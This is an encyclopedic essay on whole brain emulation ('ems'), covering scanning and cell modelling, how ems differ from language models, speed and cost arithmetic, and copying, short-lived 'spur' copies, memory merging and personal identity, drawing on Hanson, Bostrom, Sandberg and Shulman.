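# Emulated human minds (ems) as a route to artificial intelligence

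## What an em is and how it differs from other AI

An em, short for "brain emulation", is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces the working of one particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Earlier writers called it an upload. Making one would require whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and then running a model of its cells and connections on a computer. Nobody has built an em, and scientists have not yet faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has 302 neurons. Nearly everything people have written about ems is therefore argument, economic modelling or fiction. Ems attract interest because they would begin with a human being's habits and wants, yet whoever ran one could speed it up, store it in a file and copy it like any other program.

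A few works dominate the fairly small literature on ems. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that lays its hand on a patient's exposed brain and scans the first few millimetres through microscopic instruments, a scene retold in the critical essay *Pattern Identity*. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen, including to the labour market, if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write intelligent software. Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), usually known as the Roadmap, describes the technologies the project would need and where it might fail. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, presents emulation and hand-built AI as two routes to machines far more capable than people. Hanson's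 *The Age of Em* (2016) is a book about the society that ems might form.

### A scan, cell models and a computer

Hanson's 1994 article describes how to make an em. Researchers learn to identify small brain units, such as synapses or single cells, and work out how the state of each unit changes with the signals it receives. They take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. Then they run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Hanson argued that if the models of the units are good enough, the whole model should respond to an input with the same sort of output as the original brain, even if it misses some details.

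The scan has to be extremely fine. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, can measure 50 nanometres or less, and most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the Roadmap thought a scanner would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. No existing method comes near that in a living brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image them, typically with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The procedure destroys the brain. Electron microscopy also shows shapes well but reveals little about which receptors and ion channels are where, and these help determine how strongly a synapse acts.

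Even a perfect brain scan records only a single moment. To run it as an em, the builders also need a rule for each type of cell and synapse that gives its next state from its present state and its inputs. The 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the search for these rules "functionalization" and divides it by timescale. The biophysics of how a neuron responds within milliseconds is well established, but how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours, days and weeks is much less clear. A model with only the fast rules would have frozen connections. It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories, which rules it out for most jobs.

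How much detail the rules must include is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels, from large functional modules of the mind down to quantum interactions within molecules. Participants in an informal poll at their workshop settled on levels four to six. A level-four model contains networks of neurons that fire in spikes. Level five adds membrane currents and ion channels, and level six adds the concentrations of chemicals inside and around the cells.

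The computer must then store and keep updating the state of about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and estimates of the computing power this takes differ enormously with the level of detail. It must also supply a body, because sensory deprivation impairs human thinking within a few days. Hanson expected an upload without any connection to the world to go mad or attempt suicide. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a body simulator that converts the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, within a virtual world or through a robot.

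### Copying without understanding

Proponents think brain emulation could succeed before anyone knows how a brain produces thought. Their favourite comparison, which Hanson explained to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, is with running old software on a new computer. Someone who wants to keep using a program written for an obsolete machine can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, software that makes the new machine act like the old one, and run the old program on it without reading the code. Hanson compares AI research to the first approach and brain emulation to the second.

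A neuroscientist may know how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is organised that way. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that an emulation mainly needs the first kind of knowledge: a database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules that update them from moment to moment. The rest should emerge by itself. Suppose that the brain ties concepts together through synchronised oscillations, and that these arise from the properties of neurons and their networks. A correct model of the neurons will then oscillate too, even if its builders don't know that oscillations matter.

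An emulator can only be as accurate as its description of the machine it copies. Engineers designed the obsolete computer with separate layers and documented its instructions, so a programmer can copy its logic without modeling the electric currents. Nobody designed the brain to have such layers. Yet AI research and brain emulation both start from the premise that the mind is a computer, according to an essay in The New Atlantis, and such layers are what make something a computer.

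Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has scale separation, meaning that at some size between the atom and the whole organ, large-scale behaviour stops depending on finer detail. Lasers have this property, since physicists can model how their light grows and decays without following individual atoms, but turbulent fluids do not. The evidence for brains is unsettled, and experiments have shown that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Hanson was more confident in 1994. He thought that the locality of ordinary physics and the stability of brain states against small disturbances should guarantee a good enough model, "though it may be hard to find". This is a decent argument that some model exists, but a weaker one that the model would be coarse enough to measure and run.

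The Roadmap accepts that scientists would need some theory to decide which data to collect, and some grasp of higher-level brain function to test whether the emulation works. Researchers disagree about how much understanding is necessary. The discussion guide *Superintelligence 18* lists the question as a topic for research, and contrasts Sandberg and Bostrom's route, which requires little understanding, with the view, associated with the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, that the first working emulation would rely heavily on advanced cognitive neuroscience. The disagreement matters because people who understood the brain that well might be able to build AI directly from what they knew, without emulating anyone.

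### Ems beside other kinds of AI

De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch, without copying any particular brain. Today's chatbots and coding agents are examples. When Hanson first wrote, the alternative to copying a brain was to write intelligent software by hand, and his comparison with old programs explained that choice well. Training has since made the choice less clear, because developers now obtain capable programs whose inner workings they did not design and only partly understand. Copying brains is therefore no longer the only way to get intelligence without a theory of how it works. An em still differs from de novo AI in that it begins as a specific person.

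Neuromorphic AI uses working principles of the brain without copying any individual's mind. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom mention that if researchers could efficiently simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules, they might use them as a general learning system. Such a system might learn much as a brain does, but it would not have any person's memories, and there is no particular reason to expect it to share anyone's concerns.

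A partial brain emulation reproduces some powerful part or principle of the brain, but not a whole person. The Roadmap gives modest examples, such as a retina, a cluster of invertebrate nerve cells or a circuit from the visual cortex. A far more powerful version might reproduce the regions a person uses to plan and leave out those that make the person care about the outcome. Partial emulation overlaps with neuromorphic AI, but in the clearest cases its builders copy scanned tissue, while neuromorphic designers take only an idea from the brain.

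| | Where its knowledge comes from | Where its goals come from | How readable its workings are | What people know of its behaviour in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em | One person's memories and skills | That person's wants | Poor: a full record of the parts, little account of what they do | The person's life history, if the copy is faithful |
| De novo AI | Designers' rules or training data | Designers' choices and training | Good for hand-written rules, partial for trained networks | Results of tests on it and on similar systems |
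| Neuromorphic AI | Training, through brain-like learning rules | Designers' choices and training | Partial: familiar principles, tangled results | Little before testing |
| Partial brain emulation | Scanned tissue, plus the system around it | Mostly the system around it | Depends on how well scientists understand the part | The part's usual role in a brain, not its effects outside one |

The readability column is the most open to argument. In a 2016 mailing-list thread, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki debated whether anyone could extract a generic, reusable mind from scanned brains. One side compared the human brain to "spaghetti object code", a tangled old program that survives only in machine-runnable form because its source code is lost. The other replied that ems would not be much like today's software and that such analogies are tricky. In the book, Hanson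 assumes that ems can be tweaked in a limited number of ways but not usefully reorganised. He does expect a crude form of mind-reading, in which one em sets its brain areas to match the activity in another's and so picks up its surface thoughts. The forum post on the AI transition favours de novo systems, arguing that developers can see much further into the internal states of language models. Developers have also had more practice with language models, because no em exists yet.

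The entry on an em's life history also needs a caution, because knowing the original person for decades may be a poor guide to the em. Drugs, lost sleep and small genetic differences all change how people think and feel. An em with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might, as the same post suggests, still be recognisably the same person but differ in temperament or in how it learns.

### Why a language model is not an em

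An em would copy the mechanism that produces a person's words, while a language model learns from the words. A language model trained on one person's letters and diaries would therefore not be an em, even if it sounded very much like that person.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally define the difference between simulating and emulating a brain. They treat the brain as a system whose state x changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and which yields outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the brain if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs within some tolerance. To emulate the brain, it must also produce those outputs by the same internal process, which means that F is the same rule as f apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

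A brain emulation probably cannot meet that standard exactly, because brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies diverge. The Roadmap therefore suggests a weaker test, which is that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that in practice nobody could tell the em's course from one the original might have taken.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Training on the writing of millions of people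 doesn't solve this problem, because it adds more outputs but still omits the brain processes that produced any one person's writing.

A convincing conversation cannot show whether one is talking to an em or a language model. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* website gives stricter criteria, based on how the program works internally. A minimal brain emulation must include approximately all the neurons and rest on an accurate map of their synapses. It must also represent different cell types, model neurons at least as simple firing points, and run at the timescale of their spikes. Language models meet none of these criteria. Meeting them would make a program a candidate emulation but would not prove it accurate.

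### Survival and work

The philosophy paper *Everything and More* opens by saying that people pursue whole brain emulation both as a way to create human-level AI or superintelligence and as a way to achieve immortality. Anyone who hopes to outlive their body this way has to ask whether the em would be them or merely someone like them, especially if the scan destroys the brain, but an employer who only wants the em's work does not. Sandberg and Bostrom list separate success criteria for filling a social role, for example by performing every task in some normally human job, and for counting as a continuation of the original person. Of all their criteria, only those for personal continuity and conscious experience seem to them to need strong metaphysical assumptions.

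In Hanson's economic argument, very few people need to be scanned, because an employer could train one em and copy it a million times. He reasoned in 1994 that even if scanning were very expensive or volunteers very rare, ems should still displace other workers, only more slowly. The labour market might therefore be transformed even if doubts about survival kept almost everyone from being scanned.

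Philosophers disagree about whether an em would be conscious. Some hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and others that the right causal organisation is enough. A 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em* complains that Hanson only pretends to sidestep the question. But an em's effect on the world depends on its behaviour, and an accurate em would act as if it had feelings whether or not it did.

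## How fast an em could think

A living brain runs at one speed, but an em could run at any speed its computer allowed. Its speed-up is the ratio of the time it experiences to clock time. At a speed-up of 1,000, it would experience 1,000 hours in one hour of clock time, and at 0.1 it would experience six minutes.

### Why a model could outrun a brain

How fast a brain can think depends on how fast signals travel along its nerve fibres and how quickly its neurons respond to them. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares both with electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about 10 billion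 times faster.

An em can't gain the full speed advantage of circuits over neurons, because a computer needs many switching steps to work out what one neuron does. Hanson supposes that an algorithm could do this in 10,000 cycles of the fastest circuits, which would make the em about a million times faster than a person. He thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles, but he adds that energy and cooling might make the fastest circuits too expensive to use. Nobody has written the algorithm, so the figure of 10,000 is an illustration.

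The brain gets a lot done with slow parts because billions of them work at once, and an emulation could do the same. Programmers would divide the neurons among many processors, and each processor would update its own share and pass the resulting signals on. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the job to split up well. With twice as many processors, each has half as many neurons to update and finishes sooner, so adding processors makes the emulation run faster. This wouldn't work for a program in which every step needs the result of the step before.

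As ems run faster, the time signals take to travel between processors eventually limits their speed. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model of spiking neurons updates 1,000 times per experienced second. At a speed-up of 1,000, each update must finish within a millionth of a second, during which a signal at half the speed of light travels 150 metres. At a speed-up of a million, it travels 15 centimetres. If signals must cross the whole machine within a single update, an em this fast would need hardware about as small as a brain, and cooling it would be a serious problem.

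### Computing power and speed-up

A rough estimate of an em's speed needs only two numbers. If C is the computing power available and R is the computing power needed to run the em at human speed, the speed-up s is

s = C / R

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the software keeps the whole machine busy.

R is the harder number to find. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate it by multiplying together the number of items in the model, the operations each item needs per step, and the steps per second. The table applies their results to an imaginary computer that performs 10^21 operations per second.

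| Level of detail | Operations per second for human speed | Speed-up on the imaginary computer | Time the em experiences in one clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: populations of neurons | 10^15 | 1,000,000 | About 2,700 years |
| 4: networks of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1,000 | About 2.7 years |
| 5: membrane currents and ion channels | 10^22 | 0.1 | 2.4 hours |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 0.0001 | 8.6 seconds |

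Across levels four to six, which the workshop poll favoured, the same computer might run an em anywhere from a thousand times faster than a person to ten thousand times slower.

Sandberg and Bostrom call these estimates "quite debatable", and one seems to be miscalculated. For level four they list 10^15 connections, 10 operations per item and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they give. With the larger figure the speed-up would be 100. Other people's estimates vary even more. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's is 2 × 10^16, which would give a speed-up of 50,000 on the same computer. Another, 10^28, is based on treating protein filaments inside the neurons as tiny switches, and would mean the em ran at a ten-millionth of human speed. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that reproduces the list, says some of the estimates do not look credible.

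Whatever R turns out to be, a large speed-up requires either waiting for computing to get cheaper or spending more. Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the computing power a dollar buys grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on the kind of computer. If such a trend held, a budget that just covered one em at human speed would cover one at 1,000 times human speed some 11 to 19 years later. An owner could have the faster em immediately by paying 1,000 times as much. In *Variations*, another chapter of his book, Hanson expects the first ems to run at about the speed of ordinary people, with an early transition to much higher speeds.

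### What it costs to run an em fast or slowly

In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) uses two ems, Anna and Ben, to explain Hanson's reasoning about cost. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory, since the contents of her mind take up the same space at any speed.

Let a be the price of the computing that runs an em for an hour at human speed, and b the price of storing its mind for an hour. Then

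cost per clock hour = a·s + b

In each clock hour the em experiences s hours, so dividing by s gives

cost per experienced hour = a + b/s

Suppose, for illustration, that a is $10 and b is one cent. An em running at human speed then costs $10.01 an hour. At a thousandth of human speed, it costs two cents per clock hour, one for computing and one for memory, which comes to $20 for each hour the em experiences. Slowing it by another factor of ten saves less than one more cent per clock hour, but the em experiences only a tenth as much in that time, so each experienced hour costs $110.

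The lowest sensible speed is therefore somewhere near b/a, where the computing costs as much as the memory. Running an em more slowly than that saves little more money. Grace reports that Hanson used rough figures for the brain's memory and computing to put this speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. The calculation assumes that the prices of memory and computing will keep roughly their present ratio, which Grace calls a reasonable but noisy guide. Even if an em could run indefinitely at the middle estimate, how much life it experienced would depend on how long its computer lasted. It would experience about three seconds in a thousand years, and about a year if it had been running since the beginning of the universe.

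There is also a highest sensible speed, which Hanson calls the "top cheap" speed. Above it, cost rises more than proportionally with speed. Between the two limits, an experienced hour costs nearly the same at any speed. A report that takes an em 1,000 hours to write would cost about as much in computing whether it was ready in six weeks or in one hour. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson assumes that cost is proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. The fastest em in that range costs a trillion times as much per clock hour as the slowest.

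Hanson expects ems to typically think about 1,000 times as fast as humans, give or take a factor of four, even if thinking faster would cost no more. An em economy might double every month or so, and the jobs of much slower ems would change before their careers were over. Much faster ems couldn't hold a conversation across their own city without noticeable delays. The estimate depends on those guesses about growth and city size. If the economy doubled once a year, an em running at only 100 times human speed could finish a career of 100 subjective years within one doubling. Hanson also thinks typical speeds would slowly fall as cities spread and signals took longer to cross them.

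### Life at a thousand times human speed

An em running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience about 83 years in a month. It would experience six weeks in an hour, and more than a year while a human colleague went home for the night. An economy that doubled every month would double about once in the em's lifetime, which is slower than economies grow today. Hanson emphasizes that growth that looks explosive to people would look slow to the ems who produced it.

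The em could have pleasant virtual surroundings that run at its own pace, though the rest of the world would seem slow to it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a virtual world convincing to all the senses needs several hundred trillion operations per second at human speed. Running that world 1,000 times faster takes 1,000 times as many, which is still less than a thousandth of what the em's own brain needs at level four.

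Conversation suffers first. People react in about a tenth of a second at best, so in a virtual meeting nobody notices a delay shorter than that. For an em at speed-up s, a tenth of an experienced second lasts 0.1/s seconds on the clock. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second and has to go there and back, so the greatest distance for easy conversation is

300,000 × 0.1 / (2s) = 15,000/s kilometres

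The faster ems think, the closer together they must be to talk without a noticeable delay. At human speed the limit is about 15,000 kilometres, or three-quarters of the way to the opposite side of the Earth. At 1,000 times human speed it is 15 kilometres, and perhaps 10 in practice, because light travels only about two-thirds as fast in glass fibre as in a vacuum. At that speed, an em in London who spoke to one in New York would experience a wait of more than half a minute before the answer began. In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) extended the calculation to 16 million times human speed, where the two speakers would have to be within a metre of each other, which he called "a very small distance to cram hardware into".

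Physical work would be slower still. A cell culture that needs a day to grow would take 2.7 experienced years, and a seven-month flight to Mars would take nearly six centuries. Ordinary computers would also seem 1,000 times slower. A chip running at three billion cycles per second would seem to run at three million, about the rate of a home computer around 1980. A program that keeps a person waiting for one second would keep the em waiting for almost 17 minutes. Hanson concludes that ems would turn to software that runs on many processors at once, and would have much less use for programs that must run one step at a time. He also imagines a very fast em spending its whole working life on a single piece of software, which its customers would receive after a few weeks.

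### Bodies, bosses and social class

Most ems in Hanson's scenario have desk jobs in virtual reality, where they can be any height. In the 2012 talk he guesses that perhaps a fifth of the work would be physical, and he matches the size of those workers' bodies to the speed of their minds. The human reaction time of a tenth of a second roughly matches the fastest rhythm at which human limbs move. Shorter limbs can move back and forth more quickly, and Hanson assumes the rhythm speeds up in proportion as the body shrinks. An em that thinks 16 times faster than a person would then feel at home in a body 16 times shorter, about ten centimetres tall. For the typical em, he arrives at a height of two millimetres.

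To an em in such a body, gravity would seem 1,000 times weaker, measured in body heights and experienced seconds, although things would still fall at the usual rate. Hanson also expects winds to seem stronger. A computer able to run the em presumably wouldn't fit inside a two-millimetre body, so the em would have to control the body from hardware nearby. When an audience member objected to tiny bosses, Hanson replied that body size would depend on the task. An em in a miniature factory might want a very small body, and an em steering a supertanker could be large and slow.

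Hanson expects ems to settle at a few standard speeds, because it is easier to talk to someone who thinks at the same pace. Each speed would be about eight times faster than the one below. The groups would become something like social classes. "Fast is basically high class", Hanson told his audience. Fast ems would tend to be rich, to win arguments and to occupy the middle of the city, where the short distances suit them. He suggests counting votes by speed, since an em at 1,000 times human speed experiences a thousand times as much time as a human during any government's term.

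Faster ems would also tend to be the managers. Hanson describes a firm with 341 employees, in which every four people report to one boss, every four bosses report to another, and so on to the top. The 21 most senior people spend most of their time in meetings, trying to keep one another informed. Hanson would replace them all with a single em running 21 times faster, who would need fewer meetings. His subordinates would speed up for a while whenever he had to talk to them.

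The cost formula gives no reason to speed up only the bosses. A firm could also replace its 256 ordinary workers with 16 ems running 16 times faster, which would take the same computing power and a sixteenth of the memory. Hanson answers that a fast em can coordinate more tasks, while a slow em can do fewer tasks better. This is plausible for a firm whose workers have different skills or operate slow machinery, but less convincing for a team that writes software, and Hanson does expect programmers to be among the fast ems.

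### Speed and superintelligence

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is equivalent to a human's but thinks much faster. Strong superhumanity would require more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

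Bostrom calls a fast mind a "speed superintelligence". *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to his book, distinguishes it from two other kinds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't manage in practice at any speed. By this classification, a fast em is superintelligent even if it never has a thought its original couldn't have had. Bostrom also argues that any of the three kinds could eventually produce the others. For instance, ems that were only fast might use their extra time to design better minds.

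*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom on what an em could do with more speed. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a human friend dropped a teacup, the em would see it fall slowly towards the carpet for several hours, and would have time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. (A fall from waist height would actually last a little over an hour for the em.) At a million times human speed, the em could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

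The arithmetic is right for a thesis that consists entirely of thinking. Suppose instead that a research project takes a human nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. An em at 1,000 times human speed would do the thinking in a little over three days, but the experiments would still take a year. The project would finish about ten times sooner, and an em at a million times human speed would save only another three days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The same limit would apply to using fast ems to fit years of safety research into a short lead over rival AI developers. Mathematics and software design would gain far more than drug trials, although even programmers must wait for their programs to run.

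Other people can cause delays too. A fast em who needs a signature, a delivery or an opinion from someone at human speed has to wait for it, and the wait feels much longer to the em than it would to a human. Ems who dealt mainly with one another could avoid some of these delays if they lived close together.

It is also unclear how much discovery a given amount of thinking yields. In the discussion below the reading guide, one participant reports that he counted significant advances in four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames organisation, because scientists can read and absorb only so much of one another's work. Others reply that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says each experiment in the field had to be much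 harder than the last. These are informal counts and personal recollections, but the two explanations have different consequences for ems. If people read too slowly, speed would help, because a community of fast ems would also read faster. If each discovery needs a more elaborate experiment than the one before, the share of research that speed cannot shorten may keep growing.

An em might wear out even if it never had to wait for anything. Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with experience, as old people and old software do, and to lose their jobs to younger ems after a few centuries of experience. At a million times human speed, three centuries take about two hours and forty minutes. By then, Bostrom's em would be past its best, with most of its millennium of work still to do, unless someone had replaced it with a fresher copy.

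Hanson doesn't think the speed of ems would do much for economic growth. He attributes most of the growth in his scenario to factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines. His cost argument also supports this view, because one em at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much computing as 1,000 ems at human speed. An employer could get more hours of work at nearly the same price by running one em faster or by running more copies, and would pay for speed mainly when the work is urgent or hard to divide.

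## Memory, copying and deletion

An employer can replace a worn-out em with a fresher copy because everything the em knows is in a file. This file is called a saved state, and whoever holds it can restart the em from the moment it was saved. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save one at least every five minutes of experienced time, which is every 0.3 seconds of real time for an em running 1,000 times faster than a human. If a fire destroyed the em's computer but the files were stored elsewhere, the em would lose at most five minutes of memory.

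A copy starts with all the memories and skills of the em it came from, and the two diverge as they have different experiences. An em therefore has to be trained only once, and every copy made afterward remembers the training as its own. Hanson expects employers to want workers who are reliably alike but trainees who turn out very differently from one another. If a hundred copies take a hundred different courses, only one has to do outstandingly well, because the employer can copy that one.

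An owner could also end a running em and restart it from a file saved the day before. The restarted em would have no memory of the day since, but its colleagues would still remember their conversations with it, and recipients would still have any messages it sent.

Some of the uses Hanson suggests depend on this kind of forgetting. A copy could inspect private records for the police, report any crimes it found and then end, so that no one learns what else it read. Two ems who don't fully trust each other could each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe" that lets out only a single yes or no. Inside, one copy explains its secret reasons to the other, which answers whether it agrees. The listening copy's original then learns whether the reasons would have persuaded it, without learning what they were.

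### An ordinary memory in an unusual container

None of this would improve an em's recall. An em has the mental habits of the person it came from, so it would forget names, misremember arguments and be reminded of a holiday by a smell. The saved state contains every memory the em has, but it stores them as the strengths of trillions of connections, with no index, so nobody could search it for a particular memory. The practical way to find out what the em had for breakfast would be to start a copy and ask it.

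Hanson notes that courts could use archived copies to establish what an em knew or intended at the time of an act. A copy from that day would not have had years to forget or to improve its story, as a human witness may have had, although it could still lie. Hanson also expects ems to keep searchable audio-visual recordings of their lives. These would be separate from memory, so an em that looked up an old conversation would be like a person watching a home video.

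### Working always at one's best

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how employers could use saved states to get more work out of the same computer. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are, and they do no work while they sleep. An employer could therefore save an em regularly and keep the file from its most productive moment, such as 9:40 on a morning when the em has slept well and just settled down to work.

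When a short task arrives, the employer starts a copy from the file saved at 9:40 and gives it the task. The copy works for 40 minutes of its own subjective time and hands over the result. The employer then deletes the copy, which frees the computer to run another from the same file. Every short task therefore gets a worker at its best, and no copy runs long enough to need sleep.

Some jobs take longer than the peak lasts. A lawyer, for example, may have to read a long contract before answering any questions about it. Shulman proposes letting one copy read the contract, saving it again afterwards, and starting further copies from the new file. Each of these copies answers one question and then ends.

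Shulman guesses that the procedure might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. A simple model shows where a figure like that could come from. Suppose that an ordinary em works h hours out of every 24 it experiences, at an average fraction q of its peak productivity. Peak-state copies work all 24 hours at the peak, so

gain = 24 / (h·q)

The gain is 5 for an em that works eight hours a day at 60% of its peak. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, which would make the gain 2.5 if they averaged 80% of their peak. These gains depend on each copy starting work at once. If each copy spent the first quarter of its hour reading notes from earlier copies, output would fall by a quarter.

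Hanson calls a short-lived copy a spur. In his scenario, an em makes a spur at the start of a workday, and the spur ends or retires by the end of the day. He estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects most ems to be spurs, and spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, often in tasks that last about an hour as the spur experiences it.

The disadvantage is that the em who made the spur learns nothing from the work. A surgeon who sent spurs to a thousand operations would be no better at surgery afterward. Ems would therefore have a reason to give routine work to spurs and do instructive work themselves.

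### Why an em might have to retire

Hanson argues that ems would lose flexibility with experience, as old software does. Lemire (2015) turns the idea into a "law of computing" that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. The explanation is that each adaptation builds on earlier ones. A mechanic can replace a worn car part without disturbing the others, but a habit formed at 30 may support hundreds of later habits, so nobody can replace it with a better one.

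The evidence that ems would become less flexible with experience is weak. Old people tend to be less flexible than young ones, but their brain tissue has also aged, and an em's model cells need not wear out. Nobody has lived long enough to show what two or three centuries of experience do to a mind. The comparison with aging software is also disputed. *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a programmer whose Java tools date from 1998 or earlier and have become more flexible with repeated updates. The programmer adds that if old software became less flexible, every new company would have to write its own database and web server.

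These examples count against a universal law of decay, but they are weaker evidence that ems could avoid it. The people who updated those tools could read the code, while Hanson assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to reorganise an em. He has also acknowledged that generalist species seem to be an exception in nature, since they stay adaptable over very long periods even though individual animals age. This suggests that decay is avoidable in principle but difficult to avoid.

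A saved state offers only a partial escape from ageing. Hanson puts the most productive age at 50 or more experienced years, depending on the job. An em of 250 could regain its flexibility by returning to a file saved at 50, but it would lose 200 years of knowledge. If an employer kept using the same file, the worker would stay flexible but its knowledge would go out of date. If the economy doubled every month, a file saved a year ago would hold someone trained for an economy about 4,000 times smaller. Hanson expects old ems to retire instead and run slowly and cheaply.

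### Why two copies cannot simply become one

If copies could pool what they learned, an em could send out a hundred spurs in the morning and remember all their work in the evening. Merging their memories is difficult because a brain stores what it learns by changing its connections, and the same connection can take part in many memories. Two copies that learn different things start with the same network but change it in different ways, and changes that work in each copy may not work when combined.

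A toy example with one neuron shows the difficulty of merging what two copies have learned. The neuron fires when its active inputs add up to at least 11. It has three inputs, for a bell, a light and a smell, each with a strength of 4, so no two of them can make it fire. One copy learns to react to the bell and light together by strengthening the bell's connection from 4 to 8. The other learns to react to the bell and smell together by making the same change. In both copies, the bell alone still doesn't make the neuron fire. But adding both changes to the original neuron raises the bell's connection to 12, so the merged neuron fires whenever the bell rings.

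Averaging the two copies would avoid this mistake but cause another. If only one copy had learned anything, the averaged connection would have a strength of 6. The bell and the light would then add up to 10, which is too little, so the merged em would lose the lesson. Merging copies of a real brain would raise this problem across trillions of connections, too many for anyone to check one by one.

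In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson argues that innovation suffers if a single central em does all its work through brief copies, because the copies' separate discoveries cannot easily be merged back into one mind. The employer could let the copies live longer and specialise, but would then have many different ems. An em trained to be good at the average task may be much worse at each particular task than the best specialist. This limits the peak-state procedure but does not rule it out. Copies can still leave written reports, which may be enough for checking invoices but are a poor substitute for practice in a craft.

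Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012) considers joining minds while they run, rather than combining two files, through artificial connections between two or more brains. A few connections might only improve communication, while a large number might turn two minds into one. This would be like reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. One route they propose is an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as closely as its natural parts work with each other. They also suggest that people might share memories without merging permanently.

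Hanson claims that merging may not be easy, and Sotala and Valpola's scenarios are compatible with that. Joined minds would presumably need time to learn to use each other's signals, and both networks would have to keep running. Two ems with valuable skills might find this worthwhile, but merging would make little sense for a spur that had existed for an hour.

### Death or a forgotten hour

A spur can't rejoin the em that made it, so its experiences end with it. Whether this amounts to a death depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause", in the words Shulman quotes, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains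 of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being 60, and at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on back to childhood.

Shulman suggests that on such a view, deleting an em and replacing it with a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking with no memory of a night of drinking. The comparison is helpful but inexact. The drinker at midnight still has a future, because the person who wakes up has developed from that midnight mind, minus some memories. A spur has no such successor when its hour ends, because the em who carries on developed from the state before the hour began.

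Parfit's view can therefore support either answer. The spur loses one hour if the psychological links may run back to the shared past and then forward into the other copy, but it loses everything if they may only run forward. The difference matters less the longer a spur runs, because a copy that has spent ten years making its own friends would lose a great deal either way.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) examines the related question of whether a person would survive being turned into an em. He gives an argument on each side. In the argument against survival, a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, who keeps his possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see why destroying that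 brain would make him Dave.

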